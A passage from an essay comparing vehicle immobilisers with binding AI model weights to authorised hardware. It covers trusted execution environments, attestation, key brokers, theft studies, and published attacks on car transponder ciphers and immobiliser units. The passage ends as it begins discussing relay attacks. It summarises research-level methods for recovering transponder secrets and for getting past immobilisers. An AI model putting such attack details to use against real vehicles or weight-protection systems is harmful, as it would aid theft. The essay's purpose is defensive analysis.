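# Vehicle immobilisers as a model for binding AI model weights to authorised hardware

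## How an immobiliser works, and what binding model weights to hardware means

A vehicle immobiliser is an electronic device that keeps an engine from starting unless the correct electronic key is present. A thief who breaks a window and forces the ignition lock still cannot drive the car away. Owners of advanced AI models face a similar theft problem. Most of a model's value lies in its weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on suitable computers. Hardware binding refers to methods that make weights usable only on authorised hardware, meaning machines the owner has chosen. Someone who steals bound weights still lacks the hardware needed to run them, just as the car thief lacks the key.

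How closely binding model weights to hardware resembles a vehicle immobiliser depends on the details of both. The immobiliser is the easier place to start, because engineers, regulators and thieves have three decades of experience with it.

### What the device disables, and when

UN Regulation 116, as published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, defines an immobiliser as a device "intended to prevent normal driving away of a vehicle under its own power". This definition does not cover preventing towing or break-ins. The regulation also forbids an immobiliser to apply the brakes or, with a few exceptions (ambulances, or parked vehicles whose engines drive machinery), to arm itself while the engine is running. So the immobiliser's check happens when the engine is started and does not continue while it runs.

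An immobiliser usually isolates one or more of the systems that an engine needs. *Engine Immobilisers*, Potter and Thomas's study of Australian car thefts, lists the ignition, the fuel supply and the starter, alone or in combination. Older immobilisers break the circuit, so that turning the key sends no current to the starter motor or the fuel pump. An immobiliser fitted after the sale, or one in a diesel vehicle, can meet the UN rule by disabling at least two such circuits, so a thief who bridges one break still has to bridge another. The rule also allows immobilisers that interfere by code with a control unit that the vehicle needs in order to run. Immobilisers in newer cars mostly work this way, since one computer, the engine control unit, already governs ignition and fuel.

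Immobilisers of this kind are "passive", meaning they arm without any action by the driver. Under Regulation 116, the device must set itself when the driver turns the ignition off and opens a door, or at most one minute after the driver removes the key from the lock. Potter and Thomas contrast this with "active set" systems, which need some action from the user; many Porsches of the 1990s, for instance, armed only when someone locked the door, so the immobiliser stayed off if the driver forgot. Regulation 162, a separate rule for immobilisers that entered into force in September 2021, keeps the same wording, as reprinted in Pakistan in PSQCA's *Uniform Technical Prescriptions Concerning Approval of Immobilizers and Approval of a Vehicle* (2022). That wording is written for vehicles with a driver and an ignition key, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2026 proposal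 to adapt it to vehicles that have neither.

### One start of a car

The car needs some way to recognise the right key. Keypads and remote controls will do, but manufacturers have favoured the transponder, a small chip inside the key that answers an electronic challenge from the car. DST80, a transponder system that Texas Instruments released in 2008, is a good example because its workings are public. Texas Instruments kept the design confidential. Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues (2020), in *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems*, recovered it from immobilisers in Toyota, Kia and Hyundai cars and published it, along with serious flaws in the way manufacturers had used it. As designed, a start goes like this:

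1. The driver brings the key to the ignition. A coil there produces a radio field, and the field powers the transponder, which therefore needs no battery.
2. The immobiliser unit, the electronic module that does the checking, generates a 40-bit number and transmits it. This is the challenge.
3. The transponder combines the challenge with an 80-bit secret in a cipher that runs for 200 rounds. It sends back a 24-bit result, the signature, together with a 16-bit check character of the kind that catches garbled transmissions.
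4. The immobiliser unit holds the same 80-bit secret. It does the same calculation and compares the two signatures.
5. If they match, the immobiliser unit authenticates itself to the engine control unit, which then allows the engine to start.

Engineers call the exchange in the middle a challenge-response. One side sends a new number each time, and the other proves that it holds a secret by using that secret to compute the right answer. Neither side transmits the secret, so an eavesdropper can intercept the number and the answer but not the secret.

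Could the eavesdropper record the answer and play it back later? Almost never with success, and the numbers show why. A 40-bit challenge can take 2⁴⁰ values, about 1.1 trillion. If the car picks each challenge at random, the chance that the next one repeats the recorded one is 1 in 1.1 trillion. There is a second way to be lucky, though. The signature has only 24 bits, or 2²⁴ possible values, about 16.8 million, so an old signature will sometimes happen to be right for a new challenge. Adding the two chances gives

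2⁻⁴⁰ + (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰) × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 2⁻²⁴,

or about 1 in 16.8 million. The short answer sets the odds here, and the long challenge hardly enters into it. What the length of the challenge does is make a library of recordings useless. Someone with a million recorded exchanges would have the right one for the next challenge about once in 1.1 million attempts.

Regulation 116 requires much less than this. It allows an electronic key with 50,000 variants if the code changes with each use or if trying every variant would take at least ten days, and it gives 5,000 tries a day as an example. At that rate, guessing a 24-bit signature at random would take about nine years on average.

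Older transponders had no such protection. Those that Potter and Thomas class as "read only" send the same code every time, so a recording of one start can be used in place of the key, and they describe these transponders as susceptible to cloning. Challenge-response removes that weakness if the challenges are unpredictable and the secret is hard to guess and never disclosed. An 80-bit secret has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values if the manufacturer chooses it at random, and far fewer if not.

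A correct signature shows that a device with the secret has just computed it, but even a perfect exchange does not show where that device is.

Bokslag (2019), in *Vehicle immobilization revisited*, examined a Peugeot, a Fiat and an Opel. In each, the key's transponder authenticates to a module in the body of the car, which then authenticates to the engine control unit through a separate protocol. A weakness in either step lets someone start the car without a valid key, even if the other is secure. Such immobilisers have still done a great deal to prevent ordinary theft, and Bokslag cites an estimated 40% reduction.

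### What a thief of weights takes

A language model is a long, fixed series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Its architecture is the layout of those operations, and its weights are the numbers used in them. Training finds those numbers by adjusting them over a vast body of data. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

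That file holds the results of nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor without the weights would have to repeat that work. According to RAND, a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

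An intruder can steal weights by copying them and leave the original file unaltered, as SecurityWeek points out, so an inventory would not show the theft. The file's size makes detection somewhat easier, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of code. But the owner cannot get the stolen copy back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

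The obvious defence is to encrypt the file of weights. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, another AI developer, distinguishes data in transit over a network, data at rest on a disk and data in use, and ordinary encryption covers only the first two. To multiply an input by a weight of 0.37, a processor needs the number 0.37, because the encrypted version gives a meaningless product. Running a model, which engineers call inference, therefore requires full access to the decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference. The server therefore decrypts the weights into its memory, where, on an ordinary server, the operating system and anyone with administrator's rights can read them.

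The hardware industry's response is the trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's own operator. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the protected memory and decrypts it only when a calculation needs it, using keys that are generated inside the chip and never leave it. Even the core of the operating system cannot read the contents, and the debugging tools that normally let an engineer watch a running program are turned off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the isolation has to be in hardware because other software with the same privileges could bypass a software-only barrier. It also has to cover the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic and are physically separate from the main processor. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have such protections built in. According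 to Cohere, a TEE destroys its keys when it shuts down. Like a passive immobiliser, it therefore returns to its locked state without anyone having to remember to lock it.

Isolation is little use to the owner of the weights if the owner cannot tell a real TEE from a false one. For that there is attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what it is and what software it is running. As the machine starts up, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that it loads. It lists the fingerprints in a document and signs that document with a secret, the attestation key, whose authority goes back to keys that the manufacturer put into the chip. A verifier elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Any change to the program changes its fingerprint. (Some writing on AI governance uses "attestation" much more loosely, for any technical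 assurance about a model's fairness or performance, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* is an example.)

Attestation serves the same purpose as the transponder's answer but carries more information. The transponder shows only that it holds a secret. The owner of the weights also needs to know what software the machine is running, because a genuine machine could still run a program that copies the weights to an unprotected disk.

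### A yes-or-no check and a decryption key

Suppose that the verifier is satisfied. What happens next matters more than anything else in the design.

A car immobiliser gives or withholds permission for a complete, working engine to run. Wouters and colleagues found that in the Kia and Hyundai immobilisers, a small microcontroller checks the key and then sends the engine control unit a signal over a serial link that either allows it to work or blocks it. Anyone who can produce that signal by other means, or replace the parts that wait for it, can drive the car without the key. Car makers can't do much about this, because an engine works the same way whoever owns it. The regulations seem to accept this limit and aim for delay, which is valuable on a public street. Both 116 and 162 require only that replacing a major component to get round the immobiliser be "difficult and time consuming", and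 that nobody be able to defeat the device quickly and unnoticed with cheap tools.

Model weights could have a check of the same type. The program that loads the model would test whether the hardware is authorised and stop if it is not, but the weights would sit in the file in readable form. A thief could delete the check or load the weights into another program. Delaying the thief helps much less than it does with a car, because the thief works on a private copy, with no passers-by and no hurry. One success is also enough, since whoever removes the check can pass the result to everyone else.

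A check that releases a decryption key works differently. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key with a separate service, called a key broker, which releases it only after a satisfactory attestation. NVIDIA describes the same order for its own confidential-computing software, with the model's decryption keys released after verification. A thief who steals the encrypted file and deletes every check in the accompanying software still cannot decrypt the weights, because the key was never in the file. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls such a model "inert" until it reaches a verified TEE. Red Hat sells software for this purpose, but the word is fair. No car is inert in that sense, and the closest equivalent would be an engine that lacked an essential part until the key supplied it.

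Even when the weights are encrypted, an attacker can target the authorised machine, which must decrypt them to use them, or the procedure that decides which machines count as authorised. In the first case, the attacker tries to read the machine's memory while it holds the decrypted weights or the keys that protect them. Cohere itself lists physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as power use, among the risks that confidential computing does not fully remove. In the second case, the attacker tries emulation, imitating an authorised machine well enough that the key broker releases the key to the imitation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the defence against forged attestations depend on a guarantee from the service provider that the private key behind the hardware's signatures has not leaked.

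Both routes also exist for cars. Someone can extract the secret from a transponder or an immobiliser unit, or build a device that answers as the real key would. A copied car key normally starts one car, and the owner can have the locks and codes changed. If either route succeeds against encrypted weights, however, the attacker has a readable copy that runs on any suitable computer, and no later change to the key broker or the hardware can lock it again.

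## Car theft with and without immobilisers

Simply comparing theft rates for cars with and without immobilisers would be misleading, because cars with immobilisers are newer on average and a car's risk of theft depends on its age. In the early years, manufacturers also fitted immobilisers mainly to premium models, which tend to attract more thieves. A fair test needs similar cars, and whether each car has an immobiliser must be unrelated to how much thieves want it.

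Two natural experiments, events that nobody arranged for research, let researchers compare similar cars with and without immobilisers. The European Union required an immobiliser in every new car from October 1998, whatever the car's risk of theft. The United States had no such rule, and Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars there without immobilisers. From about 2021, thieves stole these cars in very large numbers.

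### The European mandate

The EU adopted its rule in November 1995, after car theft had risen steeply for several years, partly because of the fall of the Iron Curtain. This timing makes the rule's effect hard to measure, because governments act when thefts surge, and a surge may die down by itself. Two facts make the effect easier to distinguish. The rule applied only to new cars, while the surge affected cars of every age, and immobilisers spread very quickly among new cars. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

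Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this sudden change to estimate how much theft the device prevented. They used the Dutch vehicle registry's records of all cars stolen from 1995 to 2008. They picked 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class, and split each into cohorts by year of manufacture. For each cohort in each calendar year, they divided the number of thefts by the number of cars on the road, which gave them 3,597 theft rates.

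The German insurer Allianz had recorded when the immobiliser became standard in each model. The dates ranged from 1995 to 1998, so for a few years manufacturers were selling some new models with the device as standard and others without it. Van Ours and Vollaard left out any model that received its immobiliser along with a major redesign, as when the Peugeot 206 replaced the 205, because some other improvement might then explain a fall in thefts. They then fitted this equation:

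ln(theft rate) = β × (share of the cohort with an immobiliser) + calendar year + age + model + year of manufacture + error

The term for the calendar year controls for anything that raised or lowered all car theft in a given year, such as 2001. The term for the model controls for lasting differences in popularity with thieves. Volkswagen Golfs, for example, were stolen about six times as often as Toyota Corollas, relative to their numbers. This leaves β as the effect of the immobiliser, provided that no other security feature arrived equally suddenly in the same models. Central locking and alarms spread during the same period, but much more slowly.

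The estimate of β was −0.72, which the authors read as a 72% lower risk of theft for cars with the device.

### Thefts that moved to other cars

Some of that 72% came from thieves changing targets, which criminologists call displacement. A thief who gives up on a new Golf may take an old one that has no immobiliser. This raises the theft rate of unprotected cars, so the gap between their rate and that of protected cars overstates how many thefts immobilisers prevented.

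To correct for this, van Ours and Vollaard repeated the calculation, allowing the theft rate of unprotected cars to change once protected ones were on the market. That rate rose by 26%. The theft rate of protected cars was 46% lower than the rate before any displacement. The two figures add up to the original 72%, and they take the 46% as the net effect of giving every car an immobiliser. The 26% estimate is less certain than the 46%, because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The displacement should also fade as owners scrap their unprotected cars and thieves run out of them.

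Displacement to cars without immobilisers is slightly surprising, because nobody can see an immobiliser from the pavement. Hidden protection can even help cars that lack it, since a thief who cannot tell which cars will start has less reason to try any of them. But Dutch thieves could make a good guess from a car's number plate, which reveals its approximate age, and from its shape, if they knew that a model such as the Peugeot 205 never had an immobiliser as standard. The last cohorts without immobilisers, which looked most like the protected cars, had lower theft rates than older ones. This is consistent with thieves guessing from appearance, although van Ours and Vollaard had too little data on those cars to be sure.

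Theft of model weights could also be displaced. If one developer binds its weights to authorised hardware, a thief may instead steal a rival's comparable model, or a copy that the developer left unbound for some other purpose. The developer's own risk would then fall by more than the total risk. Because a single theft of weights can cause most of the harm, displacement might cancel much more of the benefit than it did with cars.

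### Fifty per cent or forty

The abstract of the 2013 working paper puts the net reduction at about 50%, which is the 46% rounded up. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts it at 40%, the same figure that Bokslag cites. Part of the difference is probably arithmetic. The equation uses the logarithm of the theft rate, and a coefficient on a logarithm is only roughly a percentage. The approximation gets worse as the numbers get larger. The exact conversion of −0.46 is

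e^(−0.46) − 1 ≈ −0.37,

a fall of 37%, which is close to the published 40%. The same conversion turns the 72% reduction into 51% and the 26% rise into 30%.

Conversion can't be the whole explanation, though. Farrell (2025) reports in *The great American car crime decline* that the published article gives a reduction of at least 60% before displacement. That is well above 51%, so the authors presumably revised their estimates as well.

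I would not make much of the gap between 40% and 50% in any case, if this were a matter of choosing one.

The −0.46 estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Both figures fall within the resulting 95% confidence interval, a reduction of 17% to 52%.

Immobilisers were worth their price whether they cut thefts by 40% or by 17%. According to *The engine immobiliser*, manufacturers had to fit 34 cars, at 50 euros each, to avert one theft, which comes to 1,700 euros. The working paper's assumptions also give 34 cars. Thieves took about 0.5% of cars a year before immobilisers, and a car lasts about 14.5 years, so 1,000 unprotected cars would suffer about 72 thefts over their lives. A 40% reduction would prevent 29 of those, or about one for every 34 cars. With a 17% reduction, each theft averted would cost about 4,100 euros, which is still below the working paper's cited estimates of the social cost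 of a theft, 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

Farrell argues that the Dutch figures are too low. Some Dutch cars had immobilisers well before 1995, when the study period begins. The study also left out sports and luxury cars, which had high theft rates, and measured displacement only for the years when unprotected cars were still plentiful. Farrell would credit immobilisers with the entire 85% fall in Dutch car theft between 1995 and 2008. These objections are good reasons to treat 40% as a minimum, but they don't establish anything like 85%. A UK Home Office study, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, also found that vehicle security had a marked effect, but concluded that security did not seem to be the only factor behind the rise and fall of vehicle crime.

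Farrell's own American data nevertheless show a large fall in thefts of cars with immobilisers. In 1986 General Motors began fitting an early immobiliser to models with high theft rates, including the Pontiac Firebird and the Chevrolet Camaro. Farrell compared these models with similar ones, mostly Ford's, without the device. Thefts of the protected models fell from an average of 9.5 per 1,000 cars in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95, while the rate for the others fell only from 4.5 to 4.3. Relative to the comparison group, thefts of the protected models fell by 77%. However, the data cover only cars stolen in their first year, so they cannot show whether an ageing device still worked against thieves who had had years to study it.

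In the Dutch data, theft rates for cars with immobilisers stayed roughly flat for up to ten years after the device became standard. At first, a thief who wanted such a car had to steal its key, perhaps from a showroom or the owner's home, or haul the car away on a truck. According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves found a way to disable the immobiliser only about ten years after its introduction, by taking over the electronics that control the engine, which let them start it without the original key. This method required access to the car's electronic system, considerable preparation and technical knowledge.

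Ten years is a long time for thieves to work on a defence that every manufacturer had to adopt. As the paper notes, a uniform rule lets them concentrate on a single obstacle. The paper's data end in 2008, so they capture little of what happened once thieves had overcome the immobiliser.

### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

In the United States, immobilisers were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia's 2011 models, compared with 92% of other makers' models (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, 2024). The two companies did install them in cars sold in Canada and Mexico, according to Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison (quoted in Dura, *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*, Associated Press, 2025).

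Despite the omission, owners of these makes filed theft claims at close to the national rate before 2020, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2024), an affiliate of IIHS. Then videos on social media showed how to start the cars without a key. The method required access to the car's interior and a couple of household objects. It cost almost nothing, and young people with no special skill could use it to drive the car away.

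*Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports 384 thefts of the two makes in Minneapolis and Saint Paul in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022. The cars had been just as easy to steal before the videos appeared. In Saint Paul, the two makes' share of all stolen vehicles rose from 3.8% in 2020 to 33.5% in 2023. Minneapolis police linked the stolen cars to five homicides and 265 motor vehicle accidents in 2022. Nationally, claims for the most exposed cars peaked at more than 37 per 1,000 insured vehicles a year, while the average for all makes stayed below three.

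In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update. Software could not add the transponders missing from the keys, so the update used the car's existing alarm. After the driver locks the doors with the key fob, the car will start only with a key in the ignition, but the protection stays off if the driver uses the switch on the door handle instead, as many people do. In Potter and Thomas's terms this is an "active set" device, and drivers can fail to set it, a weakness that passive immobilisers avoid. Some versions of the cars had no alarm and could not receive the update.

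HLDI compared insurance claims for cars that had received the update with claims for eligible cars that had not. It controlled for model, age, state, population density and the driver's characteristics, among other things. HLDI's May 2025 follow-up, which has the same title as the 2024 bulletin, added a second year of data.

| Updated cars compared with cars not updated | 2023 data | 2023–24 data |
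|---|---|---|
| Theft claims of all kinds | −53% | −46% |
| Claims for theft of the whole vehicle | −64% | −52% |
| Vandalism claims | +61% | +50% |

HLDI converts its coefficients exactly, so its 46% is comparable with the 37% calculated from the Dutch working paper, not the 46% printed there. HLDI's evidence is weaker, though, because owners chose whether to get the update. Those who took the trouble to visit a dealer may also park more carefully, which would make the software look more effective than it is. But owners in the worst-hit neighbourhoods had the most reason to go, which would make it look less effective.

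The rise in vandalism claims probably reflects failed thefts, in which a thief breaks a window, damages the steering column, finds that the car won't start and leaves. Updated cars carried a window sticker to deter thieves, but evidently many thieves did not notice or believe it. The update therefore often prevented the theft but not the damage, though the owner kept the car and the repair cost much less than a replacement.

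The estimated benefit shrank in the second year partly because theft claims also fell for cars without the update, the opposite of the displacement in the Netherlands. By December 2024, theft claims for all eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their mid-2023 peak. HLDI suggests that the update and its publicity may have deterred thieves from trying cars with or without it, which is how hidden protection is supposed to work. The fad for stealing these cars may also have passed. Eligible cars still had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicles a year, several times the national average.

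### The dispute over the software

The states that investigated the companies were much more critical of the update, alleging that thieves "could, and often did, bypass the software update", in the words of the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. One owner who appeared with Ellison had had the same car stolen nine times, seven of them after the update. The companies had maintained that the update blocked the method in the videos. In the statements that Dura quotes, neither company answered the allegation directly. Kia stressed its work with the police and social media's role, and Hyundai promised further "meaningful action".

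HLDI's figures do not show how often thieves defeat the updated software. A theft claim on an updated car can also mean that the driver had not locked the car with the fob or that someone took a bag from the back seat, and the claims data do not separate these cases. An update that roughly halves thefts on average can still fail often against thieves who have learned a way round it, so the states and HLDI may both be right.

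In December 2025 the companies settled with 35 attorneys general. They agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and to offer owners of existing cars a free zinc-reinforced sleeve that keeps thieves from getting at the ignition. About nine million cars are eligible, including those that already had the software, and owners have a year from the date of their notice to get the repair. The promise about future cars changes little, since IIHS reports that immobilisers were already standard on all the companies' models by 2023. (An immobiliser is not always enough either, as some that Hyundai and Kia did fit had weak keys.)

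The sleeve is a purely mechanical barrier. The companies estimate that fitting it to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million, or about $55 a car, close to the 50 euros that Dutch certifiers estimated for building in an immobiliser. They may end up paying far more, because a federal appeals court revived litigation over the thefts in September 2026 (Leong, 2026, *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup*). Nearly 200 American insurers can now seek more than $1 billion from the companies, according to the Ukrainian motoring site Auto24 (2026).

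### Casual and professional thieves

None of these studies had data on the thieves, so Van Ours and Vollaard used the car's price to indicate the type of thief. They relied on police investigators, who had told researchers that joyriders and people who want a lift home after a night out take cheap cars from the street, while professionals prefer cars they can sell. Converted exactly to percentages, their estimates show that thefts fell by about half for city and economy cars and by a little over a quarter for compact and mid-size cars. Thefts of executive cars fell by 15%, but the margin of error included no effect.

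This pattern suggests that immobilisers mainly stop casual thieves, but a car's price is only a rough guide to the type of thief who steals it, since professionals also steal ordinary cars for parts. Some buyers of expensive cars had also chosen an immobiliser before it became standard, which would hide part of its effect on those cars. Van Ours and Vollaard concede that the true difference between cheaper and expensive cars may therefore be somewhat smaller.

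Whether the owner gets the car back is a better clue to who stole it, because joyriders abandon cars, while professionals export them or take them apart. A review of international research quoted by Farrell found that immobilisers had reduced theft in 15 of 16 studies, and that the reductions were mostly larger for cars that owners later recovered. *Crime opportunity theory* (Farrell and Tilley, 2026) describes the same pattern in England and Wales, where temporary thefts fell faster but permanent thefts also fell enormously. Immobilisers, or the wider improvement in security they were part of, therefore stopped some professionals as well as amateurs.

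The Hyundai and Kia thefts are evidence almost exclusively about casual thieves. Attorney General Ellison's office attributes the surge to videos by a group of young people known as the Kia Boys, and to a trend of stealing cars for social status. HLDI's estimates therefore reflect how well a partial fix worked against mostly people with few tools and a method copied from others, and are a poor guide to how well it would work against a professional with specialised equipment.

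According to a report summarised by the criminal justice blogger Russell Webster, car thieves had not made wide use of technology for overcoming immobilisers, although it had existed for years. The report suggests that one reason may be that there are fewer would-be offenders. Farrell and Tilley suggest that this might be because easy thefts are often a young offender's first crimes, and fewer people go on to a criminal career when those thefts become difficult. Model weights would probably not benefit in the same way, because foreign intelligence services do not draw their recruits from young car thieves.

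That scarcity may be ending for cars too. Permanent thefts in England and Wales have recently risen again, and Farrell and Tilley think the likely cause is new weaknesses in the cars' electronics.

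## How vehicle immobilisers have been defeated

Researchers have published ways to defeat immobilisers since at least 2005. Some recovered the secret from the key. Others relayed a genuine key's answers to the car from a distance, without learning the secret. Thieves have also bypassed the key check by sending the engine control unit a forged message that the key had passed. A better cipher can protect the secret but doesn't stop relayed answers or forged messages. Most of the evidence comes from university laboratories, so it shows which attacks were possible much better than how often thieves used them.

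### Secrets that were too short

Texas Instruments introduced DST40, its first transponder with a cipher, in 1995, with a 40-bit secret. In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, Bono, Green and colleagues (2005) recovered this secret from two of a key's responses, which they could collect in as little as a quarter of a second from a few inches away. Using sixteen programmable chips, they then found the secret in under an hour. They estimated that an attack required a few hundred dollars of ordinary equipment and a PC. They started their own 2005 Ford Escape by imitating its key's transponder and turning a metal copy of the key that had no transponder in it. They also bought petrol several times in one day by imitating an ExxonMobil payment token, which used the same kind of transponder.

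A 40-bit secret gives little protection against a machine that can try every possible value in an hour. Each extra bit doubles the time, so the same machine would need 2⁴⁰ hours, or about 125 million years, for an 80-bit secret. Texas Instruments chose 80 bits for DST80, DST40's replacement.

A thief who had recovered the secret still had to get into the car and force the ignition lock, so the attack left the car about as easy to steal as one without an immobiliser. Bono and colleagues nevertheless thought the weakness more serious for cars than for petrol purchases. ExxonMobil's network could detect unusual purchases and disable the token, whereas a car has no such network and a thief needs to succeed only once. The key broker that releases decryption keys for model weights is closer to ExxonMobil's network, because it can refuse a suspicious request.

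Hitag2, a transponder from NXP (formerly part of Philips), dates from 1996 and has a 48-bit secret. NXP advertised its "unbreakable security levels". By 2012 it was the most common immobiliser transponder, used in at least 34 makes of car. That year Verdult, Garcia and Balasch described three attacks on it in *Gone in 360 Seconds* and reported starting more than 20 vehicles with an imitation key. Their most powerful attack required about a minute near the car and the identity number of one of its keys, which an attacker would have to read from the key, overhear or guess. The radio equipment cost about $200, and the calculation took less than five minutes on an ordinary laptop.

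The secret's 48-bit length was only part of the weakness, since trying every possible value on a PC would have taken about four years. Flaws in the cipher made most of that search unnecessary, and researchers got better at exploiting them. Hitag2's design became public in 2007, and the first team to study it needed two days of computing to recover a secret. Another team cut this to less than seven hours. By 2012, well within the lifetime of a car built in 2007, it took minutes.

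Some carmakers had added weaknesses of their own. Verdult and colleagues found keys with default secrets, keys whose secrets could be read directly, and immobiliser units with poor random number generators. A poor generator makes the challenges predictable, which undermines the protection even if the cipher is sound.

### Long secrets that were easy to find

Megamos Crypto, a third transponder, has a 96-bit secret. Most Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars used it when Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) examined it. Local police had told them that cars sometimes disappeared without explanation. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* shows that the cipher's internal state, the working memory it updates at each step, holds only 56 bits, so the secret gives much less protection than its length suggests. Many of the secrets they recovered also began with 32 zeros. A laptop could recover such a secret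 in a few minutes from two recorded exchanges between car and key, using 1.5 terabytes of storage.

The researchers also started several cars using an easier attack. Carmakers had left many transponders open to rewriting, or had locked them with a publicly known default PIN. Recovering the secret key from such a transponder took half an hour of radio contact and almost no computing. That much contact is hard to arrange in the street, but a parking valet or car rental firm has both the car and its transponder for much longer.

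DST80's secret was long enough in principle. To see how carmakers chose these secrets, Wouters and colleagues obtained immobiliser units and recovered their firmware, the software built into them. The main chip in the Kia and Hyundai units could have blocked firmware recovery, but this protection was off. Toyota's units were protected, but the researchers overcame the protection in the laboratory.

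They found that Kia and Hyundai built their 80-bit secrets to a fixed pattern in which only 24 bits were unpredictable. The number of possible secrets therefore shrinks by a factor of

2⁸⁰ ÷ 2²⁴ = 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶,

or about 72 quadrillion. Only 16.8 million possibilities remain. If the machine from 2005 could test DST80 secrets as fast as DST40 ones, it would get through all of them in about a twentieth of a second, instead of 125 million years.

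Toyota's immobiliser unit calculated each key's secret from the transponder's serial number, two other values the transponder discloses to any reader, and three constants. The constants were the same in every unit the researchers analysed, so anyone who knows them can calculate a key's secret without guessing. At the manufacturers' request, the published paper leaves out the constants for all three makes.

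Wouters and colleagues think one reason for this design was to make it easier to add new keys. Owners of some Toyotas can register a new key at the ignition without a dealer, which works only because the car can calculate the new key's secret itself.

The hardest part of these attacks has to be done only once. Someone has to take an immobiliser unit apart in a laboratory, but a unit from any car of the right make will do. After that, each further car requires only brief contact with its key and a few milliseconds of computing. Hardware binding would have the same weakness if many machines shared a secret, or a rule for generating secrets, because an attacker could buy one of those machines and study it.

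Even a DST80 key with a random secret and correct settings was not completely safe. In a laboratory, Wouters and colleagues measured the key's power consumption to narrow down the secret, and estimated that ten measurements would leave about 2⁴⁰ possibilities, as many as DST40 had. The estimate is partly an extrapolation, because they tested the method on one half of the secret and assumed the other half would be no harder.

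The table compares the length of each secret with the work needed to recover it.

| Transponder | Length of secret | Access needed | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 40 bits | Two answers from the key | Up to 2⁴⁰ |
| Hitag2 | 48 bits | A minute near the car, and a key's identity number | About 2³⁵ |
| Megamos Crypto, any secret | 96 bits | Two recorded exchanges | About 2⁴⁹ |
| Megamos Crypto, secret starting with 32 zeros | 96 bits | Two recorded exchanges | About 2³⁷ |
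| DST80, Kia and Hyundai | 80 bits | One exchange with the key | Up to 2²⁴ |
| DST80, Toyota | 80 bits | Data that the key discloses to any reader | A few |
| DST80, random secret | 80 bits | The key itself, in a laboratory | About 2⁴⁰ |

The length of a secret is a poor guide to how much work it takes to find. Kia's and Hyundai's 80-bit secrets took 65,536 times fewer calculations to find than the 40-bit secrets of the system that DST80 replaced.

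### Why keeping the ciphers secret did not help

The manufacturers kept all four ciphers secret, but they all became public. Bono and colleagues worked out DST40 from a rough, partly incorrect published diagram and from a transponder's responses to challenges they chose. Someone published the design of Hitag2 anonymously. Megamos Crypto was recovered from software supplied with a commercial key-programming device, and DST80 from the firmware of immobiliser units.

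A cipher is hard to keep secret because every key and every car needs a working copy of it, and anyone can buy a car key. If the cipher leaks, every car that uses it is affected, whereas a leak of one car's secret number puts only that car at risk. Owners also cannot change the cipher without new chips. A sound cipher is safe even when everyone knows how it works, but these ciphers were flawed. Outside reviewers might have noticed flaws such as the 56-bit internal state in Megamos Crypto before carmakers installed it, but the designs were confidential.

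Secrecy still has some value. DST40 lasted ten years before researchers published an attack, and the designs of Hitag2 and DST80 stayed out of public view for eleven and twelve years. Dutch thieves took a similar time, ten years, to find a way round the immobiliser. But the cipher figures measure only the time until public disclosure, and thieves do not publish what they find. Whoever wrote the software for the key-programming device must have had the Megamos cipher before the university researchers did.

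Verdult and colleagues told the manufacturer of the Megamos chip about their findings in November 2012, and a leading security conference accepted their paper for August 2013. The High Court in London then prohibited them from publishing key sections, and the paper did not appear until 2015. They understood that the manufacturer had taken measures against the two attacks that relied on poor configuration. Preventing their attack on the cipher itself would have required a complete redesign, so the extra time gained by the injunction did not help cars already on the road.

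### A genuine answer from a distant key

None of this matters if a thief can get the right answer from the owner's key. A keyless car transmits a challenge that reaches only a metre or two, and the key can answer from the driver's pocket. If the answer is right, the car unlocks, or starts at the press of a button. The short range is meant to ensure that only a nearby key can answer.

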